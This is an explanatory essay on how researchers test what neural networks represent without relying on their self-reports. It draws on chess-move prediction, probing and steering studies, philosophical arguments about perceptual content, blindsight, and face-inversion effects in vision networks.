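# Testing What a Trained Model Represents Without Relying on Its Self-Reports

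## Background: representations in a network and three ways to compare expert with novice

Maia-2 is a neural network that predicts which move a human chess player will make next. Tang, Jiao and colleagues introduced it in *Maia-2* (2024) after training it on 169 million games from the website Lichess. Its input is the position on the board and each player's Elo rating, a measure of chess strength. The aim is to match people's moves, including their mistakes, so the right prediction for a weak player is often a poor move. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues gathered more than a million positions in which the network predicts a blunder when the player's rating is low and the best move when it is high. The position and the network's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both cases.

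Two different internal changes could produce the same blunder. At the low rating, the network may no longer represent the attack on the queen, or it may represent the attack exactly as before but without any effect on the move.

Researchers can compare an expert condition, in which a network behaves like an expert, with a novice condition, in which the same network or another one behaves like a novice. For example, a language model can write as a physicist or as a schoolchild, and one vision network may name the species of a tree while another labels it only "tree". The content of a representation is what it is about, such as that the queen is attacked in a chess game or that the tree is a pine. Researchers ask whether the network encodes some content, meaning that someone could recover it from the network's internal numbers, and whether the network uses it, meaning that it helps to cause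 the output. Answering both questions requires measuring those numbers and changing them.

### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network is a series of calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. The weights don't change after training, but the network computes new activations for every input.

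Maia-2 and today's main language models are largely or wholly transformers, a design in which the layers share a running list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. A language model keeps one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the state after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out some rescaling:

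$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the first encoding of the input. The term $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention step, which mostly moves information between tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of a second step, which works on each token separately.

The vector in Maia-2 has 1,024 numbers, but in a toy language model it might have only three. Say a sentence enters the toy model as (1, 1, 0). The first layer adds (1, 0, 2) and the second adds (0, −1, 2), so the residual stream holds (2, 0, 4) after both layers.

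To interpret that list, a researcher can run many sentences with known content through the model and compare the results. Suppose sentences by self-described experts average (3, 3, 3) at this layer, and sentences by self-described beginners average (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the beginner average from the expert average gives (2, 1, 2). This is a direction: a vector along which some property seems to vary. Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. To place the new sentence along this direction, the researcher multiplies the sentence's list by the direction number by number, adds the products, and divides by the length: (2×2 + 0×1 + 4×2)/3 = 4. The expert average scores 5 on this measure and the beginner average 2, so the new sentence lies nearer the expert end. The property has to be measured from all three numbers together, since the sentence's middle number alone, 0, is below even the beginners' average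 of 2 and would have suggested a beginner.

Researchers can also use the arrow to change the activation. Adding it to (2, 0, 4) gives (4, 1, 6) and raises the score to 7, while subtracting it lowers the score to 1. The later layers then run on the changed vector, and the researcher checks whether the output changes. Any deliberate change like this, to activations or to one layer's weights, is called an intervention, and adding a multiple of a direction is called steering.

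All this assumes that properties lie along straight lines. Barez and colleagues treat that assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear readouts and steering work in many cases, which supports the assumption, but some documented representations are curved or spread over several interacting parts of the space. They also caution that a direction that steers a model successfully may be only one of several forms in which the model represents the same thing.

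### Three comparisons

The most obvious design compares networks with different training. The predecessor of Maia-2 was nine networks, each trained on the games of players at one level between 1100 and 1900, so researchers could compare the 1100 network with the 1900 network and look for what the weaker one lacks. But separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so neither the third number in a representation nor a direction found in one network has the same meaning in another. Researchers therefore have to compare something more abstract, such as which inputs each network represents similarly or which errors it makes.

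Maia-2 allows a tighter comparison because one network with fixed weights can be run on the same board under two ratings. The activations share the same coordinates, so any difference between them must come from the rating. Prompting a language model to play different roles gives a looser version of this comparison. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black instructed models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and separately fine-tuned models (trained them further) to play the same figures, so the study includes both designs. But the prompt's own text also changes the activations, so a difference between the physicist's activations and the schoolchild's may reflect the wording of the instruction more than any change in what the model encodes about physics. Jiao and colleagues chose chess partly because skill and relevant knowledge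 are hard to measure in ordinary language.

A third body of work studies how a network represents someone else's expertise. Fuentes and Mueller, in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), built their direction almost exactly as in the toy example. They wrote one set of sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and another like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. They then used the direction to score prompts in which a user asks a work question and names a profession. For nearly all of the 20 professions, the score was higher when the profession fitted the question than when it came from an unrelated field. Some of that difference could arise simply because the question and profession share a topic, so their steering results are stronger evidence. Adding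 the direction made the models' answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary, and subtracting it made them easier to read.

The same direction also affected a different task, in which the models read 111 résumés for a computing job and answered yes or no. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of three models, steering upward raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering downward cut it to 24.8%. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, only steering downward changed the rate, which fell from 78.4% to 52.7%.

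*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported something similar for users' education in LLaMa2Chat-13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 numbers. The team trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed, to identify a user's level of education from a conversation. Language models playing the users wrote the conversations. The best probe was right on 96% of the conversations held back from training. The team then used the probes' weights to steer the model, and GPT-4 judged which of two answers suited the more educated user. The best probe steered successfully on 87% of 30 questions. A second probe, trained at a different point in the conversation, was slightly less accurate at reading education (93%) but steered successfully on every question.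 Reading a property accurately is evidently different from controlling how the network uses it.

These studies measure what the network represents about the user. They do not show what it represents about law or plumbing, since a model that represents its reader as a beginner may work out the full answer and then simplify it. The same possibility complicates the second comparison. Giving Maia-2 a low rating, or telling a model to write like a schoolchild, may leave all of the model's expert representations in place and add a representation that the player or writer is weak.

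### Three hypotheses about the novice

Novice behaviour has three possible explanations, which make different predictions. Jiao and colleagues contrast two of them: the network has less of the relevant knowledge available, or it retains the knowledge and uses it differently. The third is that the knowledge may survive in a form that the researcher's instrument, or the rest of the network, is not set up to read.

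| Explanation | New probe, trained in the novice condition | Old probe, carried over from the expert condition | Intervention in the novice condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is not encoded | Fails | Fails | Retraining only the output layer does not bring back expert answers on new inputs |
| The content is encoded but not used | Succeeds | Succeeds | Deleting the content changes little; amplifying it, or retraining the output layer, brings back expert answers |
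| The content is encoded in a different form | Succeeds | Fails, or gives reversed answers | Converting the content back to its expert form helps; the same steering vector may act differently in the two conditions |

To illustrate the third row with numbers, suppose the toy network now plays chess. In the expert condition, boards with an attacked queen give (3, 3, 3) on average and boards with a safe queen give (1, 2, 1), so the direction for "queen attacked" is again (2, 1, 2). In the novice condition, the average for safe boards is unchanged, but the average for attacked boards moves to (2, 4, −1). Both groups now score 2 along the old direction, so the old probe cannot tell them apart. The groups are still as far apart as before, separated by (1, 2, −2), and a new probe would find the difference, even though the old probe's scores make the content seem to have vanished. If the attacked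 boards had moved to (−1, 1, −1) instead, they would score −1, and the old probe would rate their queens as safer than those on the safe boards.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), found a direction in the language model Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few inverted answers as examples. Along the same direction, the non-factual answers now scored as more factual. They suspected that the direction had never represented factuality, and had instead tracked which answer the situation called for, which is normally the factual one. So when an old probe fails, the content may have changed form, or the probe may never have measured that content. A direction can also turn partway. After fine-tuning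 gave a Llama model a tendency to harmful answers, Sturgeon and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees) between the old direction for truth and the new one, so they trained a fresh probe for each fine-tuned model.

Interventions can also mislead. Suppose a researcher steers the novice condition along the "queen attacked" direction on boards where the queen is in fact attacked, and the move improves. This result fits the first hypothesis as well as the second, because the researcher knew about the attack and may have supplied the information that the network lacked. Interventions are more informative when they use only what the novice activations already hold, for instance by retraining the final layer and testing it on held-out boards.

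Probes alone are not enough either. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that probing is correlational, so a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information it finds. A probe can also fail when the content is present, because the content may be encoded in a form too tangled for a simple classifier to decode. The answer may also vary within a network, since a novice condition could drop one content, ignore a second and recode a third.

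### Why a model's own word does not settle it

We cannot ask Maia-2 what it represents about the queen. A language model will answer such a question fluently, and its answer is a self-report, meaning a statement by the model about its own knowledge, processing or states.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of text that people wrote, and people often write about what they know, what they have forgotten and how they reached a conclusion. The model can produce "I never really understood trigonometry" in the same way as any other likely sentence. If the prompt asked for a struggling student, that is enough to explain the sentence, whatever the activations contain. The self-report is therefore another output of the novice condition that needs explaining, along with the wrong answers.

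*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model in conversation acts as a character, and that the same model can play characters who claim to be conscious and characters who deny it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the wider difficulty the gaming problem. The training text contains so many markers of mental life that their appearance in the output is now only weak evidence that the model has one.

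Šekrst traced this process in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), using two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training text and the intermediate versions. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge body of text used in initial training, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for later training. Removing the formatting that marks each speaker's turn returned the tuned models most of the way to their earlier behaviour. When asked for its own diary, one tuned model described an ordinary human day. Šekrst concludes that a self-report is evidence for what it describes only if it is about the model that produces it and the state it describes helped to cause it. None of the models tested met both conditions, and trained denials fail this test as trained claims do. These were small models, of 410 million to 1.4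 billion parameters, and the statements concerned consciousness more than knowledge, so the finding may not hold for the largest systems. The causal condition still applies to those systems, because it covers any statement a model makes about its internal states.

Anthropic expresses a similar doubt in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have and acknowledges that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what is happening inside it. These doubts don't rule out accurate self-report. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Perez and Long judged the reports of then-current models to be spurious for many reasons, but proposed training models toward something like introspection and then checking their statements against their internals. That check requires measuring the internal state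 without relying on the model's reports.

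## Philosophical arguments: what would show that a content is represented

Philosophers of perception compare experts with novices to work out what visual experience represents. When a birdwatcher and a beginner look at the same wren in the same light, the bird looks different to the birdwatcher. Her visual experience may represent it as a wren, or it may represent only colours and shapes, as the beginner's does, and she may judge afterwards that it is a wren. Susanna Siegel developed the method of phenomenal contrast to decide such cases and applied it at length in *The Contents of Visual Experience* (2010). "Phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like for the person who has it.

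Introspection alone would not settle what an experience represents. In *How Can We Discover the Contents of Experience?* (2007), Siegel describes someone looking at a bowl of wax cherries. If visual experience represents only colours and shapes, this person's experience is accurate, because the wax really is red and round. If it represents cherries, the experience is an illusion. Both descriptions seem to fit, even after more introspection. Siegel's method therefore uses introspection only to notice that two experiences differ, and relies on argument to work out what they represent.

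### The pine tree argument

Imagine someone who has never seen a pine tree and takes a job cutting down all the pines in a mixed grove. A colleague points out which trees are pines, and after some weeks the new worker spots them immediately. Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, quotes Siegel's argument about this case in order to criticise it. In plainer words, it compares the worker's experience of a tree before and after training:

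- **Premise 0.** The two overall experiences differ in what they are like.
- **Premise 1.** If they do, then the visual parts of those experiences differ in what they are like.
- **Premise 2.** If the visual parts differ in what they are like, they differ in content.
- **Premise 3.** If they differ in content, they differ over kinds of thing, such as being a pine tree.

So the trained worker's visual experience represents the tree as a pine. Introspection supports premise 0, which hardly anyone disputes. Siegel defends the other premises as the best explanation of the contrast, so a critic can resist them by offering an equally good alternative explanation.

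One rival explanation challenges premise 1. It holds that the tree looks exactly as it always did, but the expert now also judges it to be familiar, or feels that it is. Siegel replies that if the expert is told the whole forest is a hologram, he stops believing that he is looking at a familiar tree, but the scene can still look the same to him. Her opponents might say instead that he entertains the thought without believing it. She answers that someone can see a pine without having any such extra thought. Robinson (2014) argues in *Concept Acquisition and Experiential Change* that ruling out beliefs and entertained thoughts doesn't rule out a feeling of familiarity. This objection is hard to escape, since the opponents had proposed a feeling to begin with. Robinson adds that even if the feeling did involve a belief, it could be the belief that something here has a familiar look, which the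 expert can keep after hearing about the hologram.

Premise 2 fails if the change is a raw feel with no content. Speaks (2006) replies, in the lecture notes *Which properties can be part of the content of experience?*, that an impression of familiarity always represents something as familiar. That may save premise 2, but it casts doubt on premise 3, because representing a tree as familiar is not the same as representing it as a pine.

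Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. Training might teach the worker to see what philosophers call a shape gestalt, a complex shape made up of the typical leaves, trunk and branches and their arrangement. Siegel objects that a shape general enough to fit every pine would fit other things too, just as a handgun, a drill and a hair drier share an outline. The worker would probably also have experienced such a general shape before training. Jagnow (2015), in *Can We See Natural Kind Properties?*, answers that a gestalt includes the way a thing divides into parts, and a drill divides differently from a hair drier. Jagnow's example is a line drawing that people can see as either a chef or a dog. The lines stay the same, but the chef's hat becomes the dog's leg, tail and part of its torso.

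Siegel also replies that a face can look different once you learn that its expression means doubt, though it seems implausible that you now see new shapes in it. Jagnow answers that perhaps you do see new shapes, or that the change may not be sensory. And even if visual experience does represent emotions, it doesn't follow that it represents species. Jagnow claims only that gestalts explain the contrast as well as kinds do.

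A change in attention could also explain why pines look different to people who have learned to recognise them. The philosopher Richard Price suggested that once people can recognise pines, they start attending to the features that set them apart, such as the bark. On Connolly's account, the change in attention comes first. The learner's attention varies at random, and ways of attending that happen to separate pines from other trees get reinforced until the learner can recognise pines. People who sort day-old chicks by sex seem to learn like this. By their own estimate they need about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and they are unaware of how their attention has changed. If Connolly is right, a beginner could by chance briefly attend as an expert does, and see the tree as the expert does, before being able to recognise a pine. The new look would then come before the ability that Siegel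 uses to explain it.

Koksvik's *Phenomenal Contrast* makes a more general objection. At any moment a person has many bodily sensations, moods, memories and shifts of attention, and most last only briefly. Any two moments therefore differ in dozens of ways, any of which could explain why the overall experiences differ. A philosopher can stipulate that everything else stays fixed, but Koksvik finds that the more of these differences one removes, the less sure one becomes that the experiences would differ at all.

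Siegel and Byrne returned to the debate, which remains open, in *Rich or Thin?*. Byrne proposed asking what information the visual system, treated as a self-contained module, passes on to the rest of the mind. Siegel regards that as a separate question from what conscious experience presents, but researchers can ask it about a network.

### From a felt difference to a measured one

For a network, premise 0 is the claim that the same input produces different activations in the expert and novice conditions. Anyone with access to the network can check this by subtracting one set of activations from the other. The claim shows very little because it is nearly always true: some activations will change whenever the prompt or the player's rating changes.

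The toy chess network from the previous section shows how the remaining premises can fail. At a high rating, boards with an attacked queen produce average activations of (3, 3, 3), and boards with a safe queen produce (1, 2, 1). If a low rating adds (0, 5, 0) to every activation, the averages become (3, 8, 3) and (1, 7, 1). Each has moved 5 units, further than the 3 units that separate attacked queens from safe ones, but the gap between attacked and safe is still (2, 1, 2). The shift encodes only the rating. An instruction such as "write like a schoolchild" can shift a language model's activations in the same way. This corresponds to the objection to premise 1, that the contrast lies in something that accompanies the perception. A researcher can guard against it by comparing the gap between attacked and safe boards across conditions, instead of comparing the activations.

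The counterpart of premise 2, that a difference in this gap is a difference in content, can be false. If the low rating doubles every number, the averages become (6, 6, 6) and (2, 4, 2), and the gap doubles too. But in most transformers each layer rescales the vector before using it, so the layer receives the same input as before. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports an effect of scale in the language model Gemma 3. At layer 12, a single direction accounted for 92.2% of the variation between prompts, and it matched the length of the vectors almost perfectly. After Lee gave all the vectors the same length, the leading direction accounted for only 26.1%. A raw comparison at that layer would mostly have measured length. A network could use length to encode content such as confidence, but that needs its own evidence.

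Rotation is harder to detect. In the earlier example where the attack on the queen took a new form, the difference between the activations for attacked and safe boards changed direction but kept its length, so distances alone would not reveal the change. Whether this matters depends on what uses the activations. Separately trained networks share no coordinates, so a rotation between them means nothing. In Maia-2, the same later layers use the activations from both conditions, so they might fail to detect a content that has rotated.

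Premise 3 is still difficult to establish. A vision network that separates pines from oaks may encode species only indirectly, through needles, bark texture or overall outline. But researchers have an advantage over Siegel and her critics, because they can show the network thousands of trees whose outline does not predict their species and see which of the two the activations follow. Koksvik's objection also loses some of its force, because a network has no itches or moods that could change between two runs. When Lee repeated the whole extraction, the activation files were identical byte for byte. Researchers can therefore build a pair of inputs that differ in one respect and know that nothing else has changed, though changing even a single word may alter many contents at once.

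### What else representation requires

A difference that survives all these checks shows that the activations carry information. Philosophers usually ask for more before they call something a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three widely accepted conditions and turns them into tests for networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all three:

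- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to get the property wrong.

Information has a standard measure, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adopts for a similar condition. If $R$ is the internal state and $z$ the feature, then

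$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the feature and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left after reading the state. If the queen is attacked on half of the boards, there is 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. A probe that is right on 90% of them leaves at most 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53. Probing tests the information condition, while the use condition needs interventions.

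Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a language model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent the wrong part of speech. An activation misrepresents a property when later layers use the activation in the usual way and process the input as if it had a property that it lacks.

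Yetman agrees with much of this but objects to two features of it. The first is that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other, and Yetman thinks a representation should likewise explain behaviour across many tasks. For Maia-2, predicting a strong player's move and predicting a weak player's move could count as two tasks. Suppose the network encodes the attack on the queen when predicting a weak player's move but does not use that information. On Harding's account, it does not represent the attack for that task, but on Yetman's it could still represent the attack, because it can use the same information in other tasks.

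Yetman also objects to the misrepresentation condition, because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost because of how they read it. A map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who keeps to them. Yetman therefore leaves misrepresentation out of the definition. Testing for misrepresentation is still worthwhile when comparing experts with novices, because a network that encodes an attacked queen as safe has a different fault from one that encodes the attack correctly and blunders anyway.

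Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary. Behaviour alone can't show that a system meets them. A driver might reach an unfamiliar school by always turning right instead of using a map, and a driver with a perfect map might never arrive because of roadworks.

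Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, approach the problem from the mathematical side. They split a network into an early part, $f_1$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part, $f_2$, which turns activations into the output. The input comes from observing the world, a step they write as $\alpha$. The activations contain a world model if

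$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

for every state of the world $w$. The function $\varphi$ gives a simplified description of the world, such as "the queen is attacked", and $g$ reads the same description off the activations. Both have to be simple. A common choice for $g$ is a linear probe, and $\varphi$ might be anything that a person could readily work out. Without this restriction the definition would be trivial, because a complicated enough $g$ could do all the work itself.

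Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. They call a world model learned if no equally simple function can compute the description from the input. It is emergent if no simple function can compute the description from the output. This excludes a network trained to output whether queens are attacked, which would naturally encode attacks. It is causal if the description predicts some varying aspect of what the network does. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. The researchers who found the neuron could make the network generate positive or negative text by fixing the neuron at different values.

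Finally, a world model can be local, meaning that it holds only for some states of the world. This fits the comparison of experts with novices well if "the world" includes the rating or the assigned character. A network that stops encoding the attack at low ratings has a model of the attack that is local to the expert condition.

### A worked case: impossibility or a general oddness

Lee's study shows how demanding these conditions are. Lee tested whether the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small language model, represents impossibility when given text about something that could not be so. Impossibility is different from falsehood, since "Paris is in Spain" is false but coherent, whereas a figure that is both a square and a circle cannot exist.

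Lee wrote 17 families of five statements. Each family had an original, three rewordings, and a coherent control on the same topic, such as a square drawn inside a circle. The model had to label each statement coherent, contradiction, paradox or underdetermined. The underdetermined label was for open puzzles, such as whether a ship stays the same ship after every plank has been replaced. The model chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 statements. It labeled 31 of the 32 real paradoxes as paradoxes, but also 12 of the 24 contradictions, 7 of the 12 underdetermined cases and 8 of the 17 coherent controls, for a total of 58.

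Lee then recorded the residual stream just before the model began its answer and trained a linear probe at each layer to separate coherent statements from the rest. No family appeared in both the training and the test data. The best probe, at layer 18 of 34, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79, where guessing scores 0.50. Classifiers given only the prompt's length, the statement's words or the statement's letter sequences scored 0.54, 0.49 and 0.52, respectively.

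This result meets the information condition for some content, and the weak scores from the surface text suggest that the network computed that content rather than copying it from the input. But the content can't be impossibility as such, because the "noncoherent" group included the ship and other puzzles that involve nothing impossible. Every coherent statement was also a control, written to remove the strangeness from one of the strange statements, so the probe may have detected something about that role. Lee prefers to describe the content as a "broad disturbance", a sign that the statement is hard to read in an ordinary way. Like the shape gestalt, this rival content is less specific and explains the data just as well.

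Lee made no interventions, so the study leaves the use condition open. A second probe, trained to predict the model's own verdict whether right or wrong, hints at misrepresentation. It reached 0.92 at layer 17, so when the model wrongly called a coherent statement a paradox, its activations may already have resembled those for incoherent statements. However, the model judged only 12 statements coherent, which makes the figure unstable. The probe may also have detected the answer the model was about to give. This is a serious weakness by the standard of Li and colleagues, because the prompt asked for a verdict on coherence and so the task itself favored encoding one.

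Lee proposes testing pairs of statements that play the same role in the experiment, testing invented worlds whose rules appear in the prompt, and intervening on the directions the probes found. The result also suggests checking whether a network in novice conditions keeps a coarse content, such as "something is wrong here", while losing the specific one.

### Representation, report and experience

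Siegel draws a conclusion about experience because she starts from a claim about experience. An argument that starts from a difference in activations can support at most a conclusion about representation. Siegel considers how a scientist might get from representation to experience in people, by finding out what information a brain state carries and taking that to be the content of the experience it underlies. This works only if the brain state is the entire physical basis of the experience. If it is just one part, the scientist has learned something that the experience includes, but not what else it may represent. We don't know which brain states are the entire basis of any experience. We would also need to know whether a network has experiences at all, and the definitions above don't help answer that. Harding applies the three conditions only to representations in the components of a system,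 not to those of a whole person. Yetman notes that representations need not be conscious or open to introspection.

Representation, report and experience therefore need separate evidence. Representation depends on what a system's internal states carry and do. A report is an output that describes such a state. A state is experienced if there is something it is like to be in it. In people the three usually occur together, and blindsight is the best-known apparent exception.

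Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person unable to see in part of the visual field. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a patient, D.B., who said he saw nothing in his blind area. When they made him guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O far better than chance. His visual system evidently encoded what he said he couldn't see and used it to guide his answers. Many philosophers and psychologists conclude that people can represent and use visual information that they don't experience.

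Critics, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, argue that the patients have faint conscious vision and are cautious about calling it seeing. Such caution could produce the pattern. Suppose a light produces an internal signal of 3, an empty screen produces 1, and the patient says "I saw something" only when the signal exceeds 5. He will always deny seeing the light. But if someone asks which of two screens had the light, he can compare 3 with 1 and choose correctly each time. Morten Overgaard and colleagues found some support for this view when they let a patient rate the clarity of her experience on a scale instead of answering yes or no. She reported weak impressions, and the clearer they were, the more accurate her answers.

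Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey, however, tested the patient G.Y. with measures designed to separate sensitivity to a stimulus from caution about reporting it. Even on these measures, he was more sensitive when choosing between two alternatives than when saying whether a stimulus was there, which a high threshold for reporting would not by itself explain.

Both sides accept that the patients' visual systems carry and use the information. They disagree about what the patients experience. The main evidence for that is what patients say, which depends partly on each patient's threshold for reporting an experience. Training can move this threshold directly in a language model, as it did in the small models whose standard denials of consciousness Šekrst traced to a set of example dialogues.

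## Vision networks trained as experts or novices: error patterns and similarity structure

People are much worse at recognising faces when they are upside down. Cars and chairs are also harder to recognise upside down, but the difference is far smaller. Psychologists call this the inversion effect and have studied it since 1969.

The inversion effect can show what a system has learned without relying on its self-reports. Rotating a picture moves its pixels but removes none, so a system equally skilled in both orientations would lose no accuracy. If accuracy drops, the cause is in the system, and experience with upright faces is the obvious candidate. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) mentions a man born with his head oriented upside down, who recognises inverted faces better than upright ones.

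In 1986 Diamond and Carey reported that dog experts have as large an inversion effect for dogs as for faces. This suggested that people use a general mechanism to recognise whatever they know well. Most later studies of bird and car experts found smaller effects than for faces, although a 2018 study of people who could recognise individual budgerigars again found an effect as large as the one for faces. Researchers disagreed about whether faces are special, but both sides assumed that equal inversion effects would point to a shared mechanism.

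### Four kinds of expert

In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudarham (2023) tested that assumption on VGG-16, a convolutional network, which scans images with layers of small learned filters. Researchers can give a network equal experience of birds and faces because they choose every training picture, but they can't do this with a person, since babies already spend about a quarter of their waking time looking at faces.

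The team trained one network to sort photographs into 500 classes of inanimate objects, then fine-tuned copies of it, changing the weights in every layer. One copy learned 260 kinds of object, another 260 bird species, and another the faces of 260 people. In a second round, four copies learned 30 classes each from 100 pictures per class. Three of them again learned objects, bird species and faces, and the fourth learned to recognise 30 individual birds. Only the second round matched the training exactly across copies, because in the first round the bird species had about 151 pictures per class, while objects and faces had 300.

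The test was to decide whether two new pictures belonged to the same class, such as the same person. The researchers took the activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, and computed their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Suppose two photographs of Anna produce activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If a photograph of Beth produces (5, 0), its similarity to the first photograph of Anna is 15/25 = 0.6, so the pair showing the same person correctly scores higher. The overall measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen same-class pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-class pair. It is 1 for perfect matching and 0.5 for guessing.

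Yovel and colleagues computed the AUC on 30 batches of 100 pairs, with the pictures upright and then inverted. They expressed the drop in AUC with inversion as Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations. The table shows each network's result on the kind of picture it had learned.

| Training and test pictures | 260 classes | 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Individual birds | not tested | 4.79 |
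| Bird species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Objects | 2.53 | 1.84 |

The object result with 30 classes was not statistically significant (p = .07). The drops for faces and individual birds did not differ reliably in a direct comparison. However, each effect appeared only in the network trained on that kind of picture. The network trained on individual birds had an inversion effect for birds similar in size to the face network's effect for faces, but it had no inversion effect for faces.

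These values of d are very large by the standards of psychology, partly because the standard deviation measures variation between batches of pictures shown to the same network. They show that the effect is consistent across pictures, but not how much it would vary if the networks were trained again.

Yovel and colleagues attribute the pattern to how fine the network's distinctions have to be. Two faces, or two birds of one species, differ far less than a chair and a car. A network that has to tell such similar things apart becomes closely tuned to the details of upright pictures, and that tuning transfers poorly to inverted ones.

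Two experts can therefore make the same error without sharing a mechanism. The face network and the bird network are separate and have different weights, yet someone who tested each only on its own specialty would find two large inversion effects and, by the old reasoning, infer a single mechanism. Similarly, people who read only French and people who read only Japanese presumably both slow down when the page is upside down, even though they learned different scripts.

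The two networks could still compute in the same way, each having arrived at it separately. Many psychologists think that recognising an upright face depends on the spacing between its features, called its configuration, as well as on the features themselves. Yovel and colleagues doubt that this explains the inversion effect, because their pictures of individual birds have no clear arrangement of parts. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) reports that two face-trained networks responded to changes in both features and spacing, and more strongly to spacing. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports that networks making fine distinctions among objects relied only minimally on configuration. The inversion effect may therefore have different causes in different experts. Researchers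 can test this by changing parts and spacing separately, as these later studies did.

### How much practice the effect needs

Guy and colleagues measured how the inversion effect grows with training. They trained 1,224 VGG-16 networks on upright faces of white adults, using 2 to 1,000 people and 1 to 300 pictures of each. The inversion effect here is the upright AUC minus the inverted AUC.

| Total training pictures | Inversion effect |
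|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.001 |
| Tens | 0.006 |
| Hundreds | 0.018 |
| Thousands | 0.089 |
| Tens of thousands | 0.18 |

Almost all of the growth came from better matching of upright faces. Performance on inverted faces levelled off early and stayed low, but it did not decline. Guy and colleagues add that in other studies, networks trained on inverted faces did better on inverted faces than on upright ones.

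These results suggest that training on fine distinctions produces an inversion effect only after enough practice. Networks trained on only a few hundred pictures had almost no inversion effect, even though their task was to tell individuals apart. Yovel and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with 30, 260 and 1,000 classes, and inferred that the size of the effect depends on how fine the task's distinctions are, not on the amount of experience. But their smallest training set already had 3,000 pictures, in addition to the earlier training on objects.

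These scores also make a missing inversion effect hard to interpret. If a network matches upright faces with an AUC of 0.6, inverting them can lower the score by only 0.1 before it reaches chance. An object network may show no inversion effect for faces because it processes both orientations alike, or because it is too poor at upright faces to get much worse. Guy and colleagues partly corrected for this by dividing the drop by the upright score. The corrected effect was still larger for faces of the trained race than for Asian faces in networks with at least a thousand training pictures.

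### Novices at faces

Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, found that networks trained on ordinary object categories were a better starting point for learning cars or birds than networks trained on faces. According to Yovel and colleagues, face networks need retraining in more of their layers to reach similar accuracy on other fine distinctions. If one general mechanism served every kind of expertise, training on faces should be good preparation for learning cars or birds. The results therefore count against such a mechanism as an efficient design, although a brain could still have it.

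Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, went further by training a network on about 660,000 images with no faces at all. The network could still sort faces from objects with 86.5% accuracy, but it showed no inversion effect. Its activations for different faces were also less tightly clustered than those of an ordinary network with the same design. The researchers concluded that it processed faces much as it processed objects.

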